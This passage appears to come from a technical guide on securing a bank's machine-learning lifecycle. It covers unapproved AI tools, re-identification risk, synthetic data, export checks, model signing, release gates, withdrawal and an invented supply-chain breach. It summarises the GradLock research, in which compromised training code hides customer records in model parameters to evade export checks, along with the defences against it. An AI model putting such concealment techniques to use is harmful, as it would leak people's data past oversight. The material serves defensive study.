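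AI tools that build apps are another way for data to leave a secure environment. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026), researchers at Claroc found more than 35,000 apps built with Grok Build, an AI coding tool, that anyone could open without signing in. Many of these apps may have contained nothing sensitive, and the report's summary does not give the length of time they had been open. An analyst at the bank could make the same mistake in an afternoon by asking such a tool to build a dashboard of late payments. The bank should block staff from publishing apps to outside hosting services and require sign-in by default on its own hosting services.

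### Unapproved AI services

Almost half of the employees in a University of Melbourne survey admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by putting sensitive company information into public tools. The survey, partly funded by the consultancy KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In a 2025 study of data breaches, funded by IBM and carried out by the Ponemon Institute, one in five organisations reported a breach involving unapproved AI.

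Both sponsors sell services that address the problem. The Melbourne figures depend on what people were willing to admit, and IBM studied only organisations that had already had a breach, so a bank cannot use either study to estimate how common unapproved use is among its own staff. Both studies are also old for a fast-changing subject. The bank can get a better figure from its own network logs by counting how many people send data to AI services not on the approved list.

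A single upload can expose many people's personal data. In October 2025 the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian government agency, disclosed that a former contractor had put a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows into ChatGPT in March. The spreadsheet included contact details and some health information from applicants to a programme for homes at risk of flooding. The agency initially thought that up to 3,000 people might be affected.

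People who use a coding assistant may not know how much data it sends out. IBTimes UK's *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Repositories When It Only Needed Parts* (2026) reported in July that Grok Build sent whole code repositories to its developer. With an assistant that does this, a data scientist at the bank who asked about one function could also send a colleague's notebook with customer records in its saved output. Before approving an assistant, the platform team should run it on a repository of fake files and record which ones it uploads.

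A ban on external AI assistants is hard to enforce if staff have no alternative, because they can retype or photograph what is on their screens. It is better to provide an assistant under a contract that states where the supplier processes prompts, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them. Even then, staff can leave real data out of most coding questions, which need only column names and a few invented rows.

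### Anonymised, pseudonymised and synthetic data

A leak does less harm if nobody can connect the records with real people. Hub France IA uses the definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC 29100. Anonymisation irreversibly changes personal data so that nobody can identify the people concerned. Pseudonymisation, as in the bank's coded loan records, is reversible for anyone with the key. Synthetic data consists of records that a program generates to resemble real ones.

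The group strongly recommends anonymised data for model calibration, unless anonymisation would make the data less relevant or defeat the purpose of the work. In those cases it recommends at least pseudonymisation and an assessment of how easily someone could re-identify people. The loan-default model will usually fall under this exception, because it learns from detailed records of individual borrowers.

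#### Identifying people without their names

Suppose a dataset covers all 5,000 residents of a town, and their birth dates span 60 years. Ignoring leap days, there are 60 × 365 × 2 = 43,800 combinations of birth date and sex. Assume that every combination is equally likely and that one resident's combination tells us nothing about another's. The probability that none of the other 4,999 residents shares a particular person's combination is

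(1 − 1/43,800)^4,999 ≈ 0.892

About 89% of the residents, or roughly 4,460 people, are therefore unique in the data without any name.

The true share would be a little lower, because some birth years are more common than others and twins often share both details. To identify someone whose record is unique, an attacker still needs to know their birth date, perhaps from social media, and that they are in the dataset.

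Making the data less precise greatly reduces the share of residents who are unique. If the table gives only the month and year of birth, there are 1,440 combinations and about 3% of residents are unique. But each extra column weakens this protection. Adding income in five equally common bands, unrelated to age or sex, raises the number of combinations to 7,200 and the unique share to about 50%.

The hypothetical bank has two million customers, so on the same assumptions about 46 share each combination of birth date and sex. Birth date and sex therefore identify few customers until someone adds a town or postcode. Before releasing an extract, the bank should count how many people share each combination of details that an outsider could plausibly know.

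The same reasoning applies to UK Biobank. If its participants' birth dates span about 35 years, there are 840 combinations of birth month, birth year and sex, each shared by about 600 people. Someone who also knew when a neighbour had a major operation might be able to narrow those 600 records to one.

UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone re-identified a participant without the participant's active cooperation. This is only modest reassurance, since someone who secretly re-identified a participant would have no reason to report it. The committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk and recommended outside research, including on what newer AI models make possible.

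#### What synthetic data can and can't do

To make synthetic loan data, a program learns the patterns in real loans and then generates invented borrowers. Data scientists can use this data to write and test code, and a supplier can use it to demonstrate software. No row is meant to describe a real customer, which should limit the harm if someone loses the file.

The program that generates synthetic data still learns from real customers' records and may produce close copies of some of them. People with unusual records are most at risk. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso found that synthetic data either failed to prevent attacks that infer facts about individuals or lost much of its usefulness. They also found it hard to predict which people would remain exposed. Differential privacy can limit what the generated data reveals, but it usually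 reduces accuracy.

Synthetic data also can't teach a model patterns that the generator missed. If only 40 of the two million customers are seasonal workers with large irregular incomes, the generator may leave them out or give them the repayment habits of ordinary employees. Errors and bias in the original records can carry over into the synthetic data as well. The bank should therefore use synthetic data mainly for development.

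### Where to process the data

#### Moving the computation to the data

The fixed job suggested earlier for quarterly retraining works this way, since approved code runs where the records are held and only the results leave. Hospitals can do the same across several sites through federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server.

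With federated learning, the records stay at each hospital, which removes most reasons for making extracts. Debugging is slow, however, and the results may reveal something about the records. Each hospital must also trust the training code it receives, because code from a dishonest coordinator could hide patients' data in the parameter changes the hospital sends back.

#### Approved cloud workspaces

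A workspace gives data scientists a notebook, software and processors inside an environment the bank controls. They can look at records and investigate odd results, so a workspace suits exploratory work better than sending code to a system they can't see into. The bank can switch off downloads, public links and, in many products, copying and pasting to the user's own computer.

UK Biobank's platform was an approved cloud workspace, so the approach has limits. A workspace can't reliably verify that the person using an account is its owner, although a second sign-in factor makes sharing logins less convenient. Records can leave in downloaded results unless someone checks each download. Users can also photograph the screen, which would be a slow way to steal two million records but is enough to steal the record of one famous customer.

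#### Hardware that protects data during processing

A processor has to decrypt customer records to use them, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read them, as with model files. Confidential computing reduces this risk by using processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside the chip.

The bank first asks the machine for an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. If the statement matches what the bank approved, the bank releases the key that decrypts the data. The cloud provider's staff then can't simply read the customer records out of memory. Some graphics processors offer similar protection, so the approach can work for large models too.

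The bank still has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways round such protections. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, fitted between a server's processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use these keys to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the manufacturers consider outside the scope of their protections, so a bank still needs a provider with good physical security.

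The hardware also does nothing about a malicious package that the bank itself has approved and loaded into the protected area.

For the loan-default model, the bank could use a workspace for exploration and a fixed job for retraining. Adding protected hardware makes sense where the jobs run on a provider's machines, but all these arrangements still need a check on what leaves the secure environment.

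### Export checks

An export check is a review of anything, including a model file, before it leaves a secure environment. At the bank, it could work like this:

1. The data scientist puts the file in a holding area and states its contents, purpose and destination.
2. A program opens the file, rejects formats it can't read, and looks for customer codes, long tables and rows that match the source data.
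3. A reviewer from outside the project examines anything the program flags, and every model file.
4. The system releases the approved file and keeps a copy with its hash, the requester's name and the reviewer's name.

The program that screens exports has to check each file's contents, because the requester chooses the file's name and description. UK Biobank's platform had no such check, so users could export modified participant tables as results.

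Institutions could also give each project different customer codes, which wouldn't prevent a leak but would help narrow down its source. UK Biobank traced one listing to an approved project using the coded identifiers in a screenshot.

Tables without individual records can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a data scientist exports a table showing that 12 customers at a small branch earn €40,000 on average. A month later, one customer has left, and a new table shows an average of €38,000 for the other 11. The totals are €480,000 and €418,000, so the customer who left earns €62,000. Both tables would have met a minimum group size of ten. The reviewer therefore needs to compare new exports with earlier ones, and to check charts as well, because each dot may represent one person.

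#### The work involved

UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time staff to check its researchers' exports by hand. It was already buying an automated system, partly based on AI, and in June planned to have it working in early 2027. According to its summary of the recommendations, researchers will get no newly linked health records until the recommended security measures are in place.

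The bank's task is much smaller. If each of its 40 data scientists exports five files a week and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a week. If the program can safely clear 80% of the files, reviewing the rest takes ten hours. The bank can reduce this time further by letting colleagues view results inside the workspace.

A limit on file size is a quicker measure. UK Biobank announced one in its first response, together with daily monitoring of exports. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank said it expected the limit to severely restrict what people could take. The effect depends on how much space each record needs. At 100 bytes per customer, a 10-megabyte file can hold 100,000 loan records, and someone can export several files. Many neural networks are larger than 10 megabytes, so the same limit would block legitimate models. Daily monitoring may also find a problem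 only after the file has left.

The committee thought that once UK Biobank had a manual or automatic output check, a repeat of the incident "should no longer be possible". That may be true of plain tables, but someone who expects a check can disguise the records. The committee recognised part of this problem when it warned that people might be able to extract participants' data from trained AI models. Training can leave some of the data in a model by accident, and malicious software can also put it there on purpose.

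### Records hidden in model files

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrated an attack called GradLock, in which compromised training software hid copies of training records in the parameters of the model it was training. Anyone who knew where to look could recover the records from the finished model file. The software needed no internet connection, so blocking outbound traffic would not have stopped it. An export check that looked only for tables would have let the file through.

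The researchers tested three convolutional and two transformer designs for image classifiers, trained to recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects or faces. They hid 100 images in a model and recovered near-perfect copies. With the standard settings, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points in one test, so ordinary validation would probably not reveal the hidden images. Compression, further training or removing 30% of the model's parameters damaged the images, but the faces remained recognisable.

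The study did not include loan tables or decision trees, but a rough calculation suggests why a bank should care about its results. The standard settings left room for about 146 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, or about 1.8 million numbers. If the method worked equally well for loan records, that would be enough for some 60,000 of them with 30 numerical fields each. A small regression model has too few parameters to hold a comparable amount of data.

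#### The test with students

Kim and colleagues also gave the compromised software to 30 final-year software students as part of a course project. The students had taken a basic AI course but were not security experts. They had to train a model to recognise a particular person's face, and their grades depended mainly on how well it performed. Of the 30 students, 28 (93.3%) missed the malicious logic.

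That exact figure is doubtful. The paper also gives 93.3% (28 of 30) for the students who ran the code without examining it and for those who submitted the resulting model. But it reports that only one student (3.3%) found the malicious logic, with help from an AI code-review tool, which would mean that 29 missed it. It also reports that five students tried to inspect the code, which seems inconsistent with 28 running it unexamined.

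Nearly everyone missed it by any of these counts. The students had little reason to distrust code from their own course, and experienced engineers might do better. But a data scientist with a deadline and a working training script is in a similar position to the students.

#### Defences

The first defence is to put training code through the same admission procedure as any other outside package. The malicious code in the student project was in a helper file that appeared to set the model's starting values. Reviewers should read routine-looking files too, and question any code that copies training records into parameters or prevents parts of a model from changing. An AI review tool is also worth running, although one student's success is very weak evidence of how reliable such tools are.

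The bank can also look for signs of tampering during training. The hidden values had to stay the same while the rest of the model learned, so a separate program could save the parameters at several points and flag large groups that never change. Data scientists sometimes freeze part of a model for good reasons, so the reviewer would need to know which parts they froze.

Checks on the finished file are less certain. Kim and colleagues suggest that rearranging the parameters could disrupt recovery of the data, but they did not test this, and an attacker might adapt. Statistical checks may detect some cases, but most overall statistics differed little when the researchers compared 30 normal models with 30 compromised ones. They think a reliable detector would need many examples of both kinds, which few organisations have.

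If a model has to leave the environment, the bank's safest course is to retrain it first, using reviewed code and only the records and columns the model needs. The bank should not start from the earlier model's parameters, because records hidden in them can survive further training. If an outside partner needs only predictions, the bank can send those and keep the model file inside.

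## Releasing, retraining and withdrawing a model

Validators test a specific model file, and the bank needs to be sure that the lending system then uses that same file. The bank can easily lose this assurance if data scientists publish models directly. Hub France IA warned in 2022 that some modelling platforms allow this, for example by letting other programs get a model's scores from the platform where the data scientist built it.

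The group accepted direct publication for demonstrations, preliminary trials and special exceptions, provided that the infrastructure and security teams agreed. Beyond these cases, the bank should either write the practice into its IT procedures or keep it exceptional. The group did not accept a model's novelty as a reason to skip existing IT rules, but recognised that the bank may need to adapt its release process to suit model developers.

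A trial of the loan-default model could meet these conditions if it scored past applications, shared the scores only with the project team, and had a fixed end date. It stops being a trial once a loan officer uses a score to make a decision about a real customer.

### Separating development from production

For normal releases, data scientists should not have write access to the production part of the model registry. They submit code, and the training service account runs it and puts the candidate model in a holding area. A separate release account copies approved candidates into production, but it can't train models or edit data. Someone who takes over the training account can still produce a tampered candidate, but the validators would have to approve it before it could be released.

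The same model can also behave differently in production than in development. Hub France IA gives the example of package versions that the team used but production lacks. Rewriting the model in another programming language is even riskier. Suppose the original program replaces a missing debt share with the average, 40%, while the rewritten one uses 0. A borrower with one missed payment and no recorded debt share then gets a default probability of 5.7% instead of 17%, and the bank grants a loan it would have refused. The bank can find such errors by running a fixed set of 1,000 test applications, including incomplete ones, through both programs and comparing the scores.

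### Recording the training run

Before the quarterly run, the team freezes its inputs: a read-only copy of the dataset, one exact version of the code and the lock file of packages. The engine then writes a provenance record, a tamper-evident account of how it produced the model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what such a record should contain. Their list is for language models but suits a lender too:

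- identifiers and hashes of the datasets, and the method of sampling from them
- versions of the training code, configuration, packages and container image
- hyperparameters and random seeds, the starting numbers for the program's random choices
- the type of processor and its driver software
- start and end times, a hash of the training log, and the hash of the finished model

The engine should fill in the record automatically, because a data scientist who completes a form afterwards may misremember or misreport what happened.

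### What hashes and signatures prove

As with packages, a matching hash shows that the file is the approved one, as long as an attacker can't also change the recorded hash. A signature adds evidence of where the file came from, because the signer creates it with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A model often consists of several files, and changing a small one, such as the list of input columns, can alter every score. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that addresses this by listing each file's hash and signing the whole list once.

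| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one whose hash the bank recorded | Who made the file |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this file | Whether that person stole the key, and whether this is the current version |
| Provenance record | Which data, code and packages the engine recorded | Whether those inputs were sound |
| Approval | A named person accepted the test results | Whether the tests could have found the problem |

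None of this proves that the model is safe. If an insider relabels 500 defaults before training, the engine produces a poisoned model with a correct hash, and the bank signs it like any other. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a genuine signature too. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) makes the general point that signed records do not automatically prove human authority or system safety.

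*Modelstamp* (2026) describes an optional check based on a secret that the producer and the verifier share. This proves less than a public-key signature, because anyone who can verify a model this way can also create valid evidence for a different one. The lending system should therefore hold only a public key, so that an intruder there can't sign anything.

Converting a model creates another gap, because the signature on the original doesn't cover the converted file. Many people run language models from compressed files made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files and found that none recorded enough about the software environment for an outsider to rebuild a file exactly. The file format has no field for this information. In a trial on four collections, they supplied the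 missing settings themselves and reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would probably solve much of the problem.

If the bank compresses its payslip reader at release, it should test and sign the compressed file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise notes that each transformation of a model requires a new hash and signature.

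#### Checking the file when it loads

A check at release doesn't help if someone replaces the file in storage afterwards. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that systems commonly download the model each time the service starts, from an address whose contents can change, without verifying it. The lending system has to check the model's name and version as well as who signed it, because an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version that the bank had also signed.

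Kliukovkin proposes that the service refuse to start if the check fails or can't run, since an attacker could otherwise just delete the signature. The proposal was still under review, but his measurements suggest that the check need not cause much delay. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140-gigabyte model, whereas a separate check afterwards added 53%, and the loan-default model is far smaller. However, the proposed rule would let anyone who can damage the stored file prevent the service from starting, so the bank needs a verified fallback version in separate storage.

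### The release gate

A release gate is a program that determines whether a model may enter production. For the loan-default model, it checks the hash, signature, provenance record and test results, and confirms that someone who neither requested nor built the model has approved it. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose can allow, quarantine or block a model, and it quarantines those with too little evidence. At the bank, a quarantined model should stay out of production until someone supplies the missing evidence. Nobody on the modelling team should be able to override the gate.

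Tan and colleagues had not yet tested their design. In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, reported tests of a gate for a harder case, in which a team reuses old test results for a new version. Repeating a fairness test makes little sense if only the documentation has changed, but an old result can mislead if something relevant has changed too. Their gate accepts a result only under these conditions:

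- Someone authorised to certify that particular test signed the result.
- The rules for the test have not changed since.
- The model's intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
- Every input listed for the test has the same hash as in the new version.
- The result has not expired.
- The model passed.

The gate also derives the list of mandatory tests directly from the current policy, so a model can't be released if a faulty scheduling program leaves one out.

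Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested the gate against nine manipulations and faults. In one, someone edited a failed privacy test to show a pass. In another, the model team certified its own work. The gate stopped eight of the nine, compared with three for a gate that mainly checked signatures and one for a gate that relied on the scheduling program. In the one it missed, someone had changed the definition of the customer groups in a fairness test, and nobody had listed that definition as an input. The researchers designed these scenarios themselves and assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key, so the result doesn't show how often the gate would stop real attackers.

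### How often teams leave out an input

To find out how common such omissions are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This open-source tool reruns a pipeline stage only when one of its listed inputs changes. For each of 38,083 commits, they compared the stages DVC would have rerun with the code and settings each stage appeared to use.

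Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of commits, however, it kept at least one result even though relevant code or settings had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The researchers checked 40 cases by hand and found that 36 were real omissions. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of commits had a materially outdated result. Evaluation stages, which produce the evidence for a release, had the highest rate of outdated reuse.

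The assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, which values homes, had this problem. In January 2024 it corrected one line in the script that calculates statistics on whether its valuations are uniform and fair. DVC would have kept the old statistics because the script was not a listed input. In the replay, outdated results were reused in 83 of the 264 commits before the office listed its scripts as inputs in August 2024, and in none of the 141 commits that followed.

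| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs needed | Commits with outdated reuse (code and settings) | Same, counting package changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rerun when a listed input changes | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also list imported code automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also treat package lists as inputs | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after a change to an unlisted file | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

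These percentages are a poor estimate for a bank. Many public projects are coursework or personal experiments, the median project had only four stages, and most commits are not releases. A bank probably reviews its pipelines more carefully, but it also has larger ones, and the rate was higher (4.8%) in projects with at least five stages. The analysis could not cover data stored outside a project, which is where a bank keeps most of its data. There is also little direct confirmation of the results. The researchers tried to rerun 40 flagged cases, but only three gave usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of them. The cause, people forgetting to list an input, is still likely to occur in a bank.

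The loan-default team releases only four models a year, so it can repeat every mandatory test on the final file. Reusing earlier test results makes more sense during development, or for a fraud model that changes daily. In those cases the bank should list imported code and packages automatically, and repeat a random sample of the tests whose results it reuses. If it repeats 10% of them at each release, the chance of missing a persistent error is 0.9^4, or 66%, after four releases and about 4% after 30. This assumes that repeating the affected test always exposes the error.

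### Staged release and rollback

Hub France IA describes two ways to introduce a model gradually. In shadow mode, the new model scores real applications, but the bank still bases its decisions on the old one. In a canary release, a small but growing share of users work with the new model. The bank could run the loan-default model in shadow mode for two weeks, then use it for 5% of applications, then 25%, then all of them.

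A staged release can reveal crashes, missing inputs and sudden changes in the approval rate. It lasts only weeks, and borrowers take months to default, so it can't show whether the model predicts defaults well. It will probably also miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody uses in that time.

To roll back quickly, the bank has to keep the previous version together with its code and packages, and practise switching to it. Keeping that version available conflicts slightly with the protection against running old signed versions. The bank can resolve this by listing in the registry exactly two versions that may run, the current one and the fallback, and requiring a second person to approve any change to the list.

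### Retraining as a change

Retraining on new records can change every lending decision even if nobody edits the code, so the bank should put each quarterly version through the same release checks. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority took a similar view in *Model risk management principles for banks*, which combined its expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically with its clause on model changes.

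US guidance is looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April to replace SR 11-7, generally calls for validation before a model's first use. The timing of later validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

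Validating a retrained model can take less time than validating a new one, because the validators can score the same applicants with both versions and study those whose decision changes. If the decision changes for 2% of the 300,000 test applicants, they have 6,000 cases to study, and should look more closely if unusually many came through one broker. The bank should set limits in advance, such as a two-percentage-point change in the approval rate, and have a person investigate when a new version exceeds them, since the cause may be a recession rather than tampering.

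### Continuous learning

Some models update themselves as data arrives, which gives anyone who influences the data some influence over the model. Suppose a bank's fraud model learns every night. A fraudster could put hundreds of small payments through a shop they control, using accounts whose owners won't complain, until the model treats payments to that shop as safe. The same attack can work against a model that the bank retrains quarterly, but the fraudster then has to wait up to three months, instead of a day, to see the effect and adjust the attack.

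#### Held-back samples

Hub France IA recommends that people review an independent sample of cases. Human review is expensive, so the sample size matters. A random sample of 300 transactions has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a pattern found in 1% of all transactions. For a pattern found in 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000. It should keep these cases out of the training data, or the test will overstate how well the model handles new cases.

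#### Limits on change

A bank that limits how much a model can change each night also needs to limit how much it can change over time. If the bank lets the average score on a fixed set of test cases move by one percentage point a night, an attacker who moves it by half a point each night can shift it by 15 points in a month. A second limit of three points from the last version a person approved would stop that attacker after six nights. The bank can also cap the share of new training records that come from any one shop or broker.

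#### A fallback model

The bank should be able to stop the model from learning and switch to one that is less accurate but harder to manipulate, as Hub France IA suggests. A version from before the last full review, combined with a few fixed rules, is a better choice than last night's version, which would already be affected if the manipulation began six weeks ago.

Continuous learning may be worth this risk for fraud, but it offers little for loan defaults, because the outcomes take months to arrive.

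### Withdrawing a model

BaFin suggests that institutions set rules for decommissioning AI systems, ensure that deleted models cannot be recovered, and deactivate outdated versions to prevent misuse. It also recommends archiving all model versions so that the institution can reproduce past results. An institution can follow both recommendations if it keeps the archive separate from any system that can run a model.

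The bank begins withdrawing a model by checking the logs for programs that still request scores. It should also check the job schedules, because a month of logs may not include a program that runs once a quarter. It then disables the model's service accounts, keys, storage links and scheduled retraining jobs.

Next, the bank looks for copies of the model in the registry, the experiment tracker, container images, the lending servers and suppliers' systems. Searching for the model's hash finds exact copies but not converted ones. Servers can also keep a copy after the service stops. In Kliukovkin's tests, a stored copy let a 140-gigabyte model restart in 11.7 seconds instead of about 41 minutes. This is useful while the model is in service, but the copy becomes a risk if the bank withdraws the model without clearing it.

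#### Backups and record-keeping duties

Deleting one file from a backup is often impractical. The bank can let old backups expire on a fixed date and keep a list of deleted items, so that staff can delete them again after restoring a backup. It can also encrypt each model with its own key and destroy the key when the model has to be deleted. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, unless a backup also contains the key.

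Record-keeping duties can override a deletion request, but only for the records they cover. For example, Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years. Banks that are providers keep this documentation with their other financial-services records. The duty does not justify keeping customers' training records for the same period.

| Item | At withdrawal | Final deletion |
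|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, approvals and test reports | Keep, without customer records | When the legal retention period ends |
| Versions used for real decisions | Move to a restricted archive that can't serve scores | When nobody can still challenge those decisions |
| Unused candidate models | Delete | At withdrawal, unless an investigation needs them |
| Copies of training data | Delete those with no continuing purpose | When any specific duty to keep the rest ends |
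| Backups | Restrict access | On the fixed expiry date |

A customer's data may also reach its deletion date while the model is still in use. The provenance records identify the datasets behind each version, so the bank can find the versions trained on that customer's data. The three-parameter regression almost certainly needs no change, but the bank has to remove the customer's record from every nearest-neighbour file, including archived versions. For boosted trees, the bank can leave the customer's data out of the next quarterly training run. If its tests suggest that the older model files still reveal personal data, the bank needs a legal reason and an end date for keeping them.

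## Testing the controls and responding to a breach

A bank can have sensible rules for every stage of a model's life but a training engine that doesn't enforce them. For example, someone may have widened the marketing team's permissions and never narrowed them. Reading the policy won't reveal this, so a reviewer has to try doing what the policy forbids and see whether the engine blocks it.

### Testing the four gaps

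| Gap | Test | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Submit an unsigned copy of the loan-default model for release | The release gate's refusal, and the list of people who can override it | The model reaches production, or an engineer approves it by hand |
| Access to the training engine | From a marketing analyst's account, run a job that tries to read the loan dataset | The storage log of the refusal, with the job's identity and the analyst's name | The job reads even one row, or the log shows only a shared account |
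| External or open components | Try to install a harmless, unapproved package in a notebook and in a training job | The installer's error and the mirror's log | The package arrives, perhaps because the installer can still reach PyPI |
| Assets outside a secure environment | Send a marked record of an invented customer towards an outside address that the bank owns | The record of the block, the alert, and the name of the person who responded | The record arrives, or nobody looks at the alert |

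Each test needs a matching attempt that should succeed. Otherwise, the analyst's job may fail because of a typing error, and the reviewer would record a pass for a control that did not cause the failure. If the same job can read the marketing dataset and fails only on the loan data, the permissions are the likely reason.

The reviewer should warn one senior person in advance, but not the staff who watch the alerts, because their response is part of the test. Less obvious versions of the test are also worth trying, because a filter may stop the marked record as plain text but let it through inside a compressed file.

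Log entries from dates that the reviewer picks are much better evidence that a control works than policies, managers' assurances or screenshots prepared for the meeting, which are weak evidence. Hub France IA suggests using, throughout development, tools whose output can later serve as proof for supervisors and internal control teams. Even so, a control can have complete paperwork and do nothing. If managers have reviewed 400 accounts every six months for two years and never removed an access right, they are probably approving the accounts without checking them.

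A control can break soon after passing a test. If it fails on a random day, a yearly test leaves the failure unnoticed for six months on average, while a nightly test finds it in about 12 hours. The platform team can automate all four tests and run them every night. Internal audit, the third line of defence, can then repeat a few of them without the team's help. BaFin also suggests penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and mentions arranging with the cloud provider those that simulate AI-specific attacks.

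### How many accounts to check

Software can list the datasets that an account can read, but someone who knows the work has to decide whether the account's owner still needs them. This takes time, so reviewers usually check a sample.

Suppose the engine has 400 accounts, including service accounts, and 20 of them (5%) have excess rights. A randomly chosen account has a 95% chance of being fine, so the probability that a sample of n accounts misses all 20 is about 0.95^n. For a sample of 20 this is 0.95^20, or 36%. For a sample of 60 it is 0.95^60, or about 5%. (The true figure for 60 accounts out of 400 is slightly lower, just under 4%, because the reviewer never picks the same account twice.)

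A clean sample of 60 is good evidence that fewer than 5% of accounts have excess rights, but not that none do. To be equally sure that the rate is below 1%, the reviewer would have to check about 210 of the 400 accounts.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single dangerous account. If one forgotten account can administer the whole engine, a sample of 60 of the 400 accounts has only a 15% chance of including it. The reviewer should check every administrator, configurer and service account that can read customer data, and sample only the rest. The reviewer should draw the sample personally, since a platform team may choose accounts it knows have no problems. If 3 of the 60 accounts have excess rights, correcting those three isn't enough, because the other 340 probably include about 17 more.

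### A malicious package in the training image

This invented breach resembles the LiteLLM compromise of October 2026. At 10:00 on Monday 1 February, the hypothetical bank puts a new training image into service. The image includes an update to a data-loading package. The bank admitted the update through its one-day route because it supposedly fixed a serious flaw. On Thursday morning a security company warns that the update steals credentials. At 10:00 the bank checks its component list and confirms that the image contains the update.

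The package has been there for three days. The bank has 60 models and trained 9 of them in that time.

#### Containment

The platform team stops every job that uses the image, prevents new ones from starting and disconnects the affected nodes from the network. It leaves the nodes switched on until specialists have copied their memory and disks, because a running machine's memory may hold the only copy of code that the malware downloaded. The team then wipes the nodes.

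The team also suspends releases and scheduled retraining, and stops the automatic deletion of old logs. Nobody should open the nine model files on an ordinary machine, because infected software wrote them and any in pickle format could run code when loaded.

#### Replacing credentials

Martin reports that after the October compromise, LiteLLM advised victims to change every password and access key that the affected computer could reach. This includes keys that the jobs didn't use. For example, a job that read only the loan table may also have had access to a secrets store containing the registry's password.

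The team should contain the breach before replacing credentials, and replace them from a clean machine, since malware that is still running would collect the new ones too. It should start with credentials that can publish models, change permissions or issue other credentials. It must also cancel the old credentials, a step LiteLLM missed in May.

In October the attacker began trying stolen cloud logins within hours, so the bank has to assume that someone has used its credentials during the three days. According to Martin, the pattern matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims with the bill. The bank should check its cloud bill for AI services it didn't order. It should also look for accounts created since Monday, because replacing a stolen key doesn't remove accounts the thief created with it.

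A decoy key gives no access, but it triggers an alert when anyone tries it. If the bank had left one on the engine and the thief had tried it as quickly as in October, the bank might have discovered the breach sooner, on Monday afternoon.

#### Tracing data and models

The job log shows that 130 jobs ran on the image, with permission to read five of the bank's 12 datasets. The storage log shows that they read three. All those reads look legitimate, but the malware could have copied whatever a job was reading, so the bank treats the three datasets as exposed. It can probably rule out exposure of the other two if the attacker could not edit the storage log.

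The provenance records contain the hash of the image behind each model, so finding the nine models takes minutes. However, someone with stolen credentials could have replaced any of the other 51 model files. The bank compares their hashes with a list on a separate system that the engine's accounts can't change, and finds that all 51 match.

The bank also has to check the data before it retrains anything. One of the 130 jobs prepared loan records and could write to the loan table. The bank compares the table with Sunday's copy and finds no unexplained edits. Without this check, it would risk training on poisoned records, even if the program itself was clean.

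#### Retraining or keeping each model

The bank can keep any of the nine models if it can show that the package didn't affect that model. The best way to show this is to repeat the training run on a clean image with the same data, code, settings and random seeds. If the new file has the same hash as the old one, the package made no difference to the model.

Large neural networks often fail this test even when no one has tampered with them, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which produces slightly different rounding errors. Similar test scores don't rule out a backdoor, since a backdoor may leave them almost unchanged.

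Proving that the old model is sound therefore takes a clean retraining run, which already gives the bank a replacement. Keeping the old model mainly saves the work of validating and releasing the new one. The bank makes these decisions:

| Models | Status on Thursday | Decision | Service in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-default model | New version awaiting validation | Discard it and retrain | Last quarter's version stays in use |
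| Fraud model | In use, retrained every night | Retrain | A version approved in January, plus fixed rules |
| Payslip reader | In shadow mode | Retrain, although it takes two weeks | Loan officers read the payslips, as they already do |
| Three marketing models | In use | Retrain when the engine has spare capacity | None, because a few days without them does little harm |
| Forecast of branches' cash needs | In use | Keep if a clean run produces the same hash | The previous version |
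| Two experiments | Never used | Delete after the investigation | None needed |

The bank also keeps all nine files inside the secure environment, because compromised training software can hide customer records in a model's parameters.

#### Service in the meantime

The fraud model is the most urgent because it has already trained for three nights on the infected image. The bank can switch quickly because it kept a version that a person had approved.

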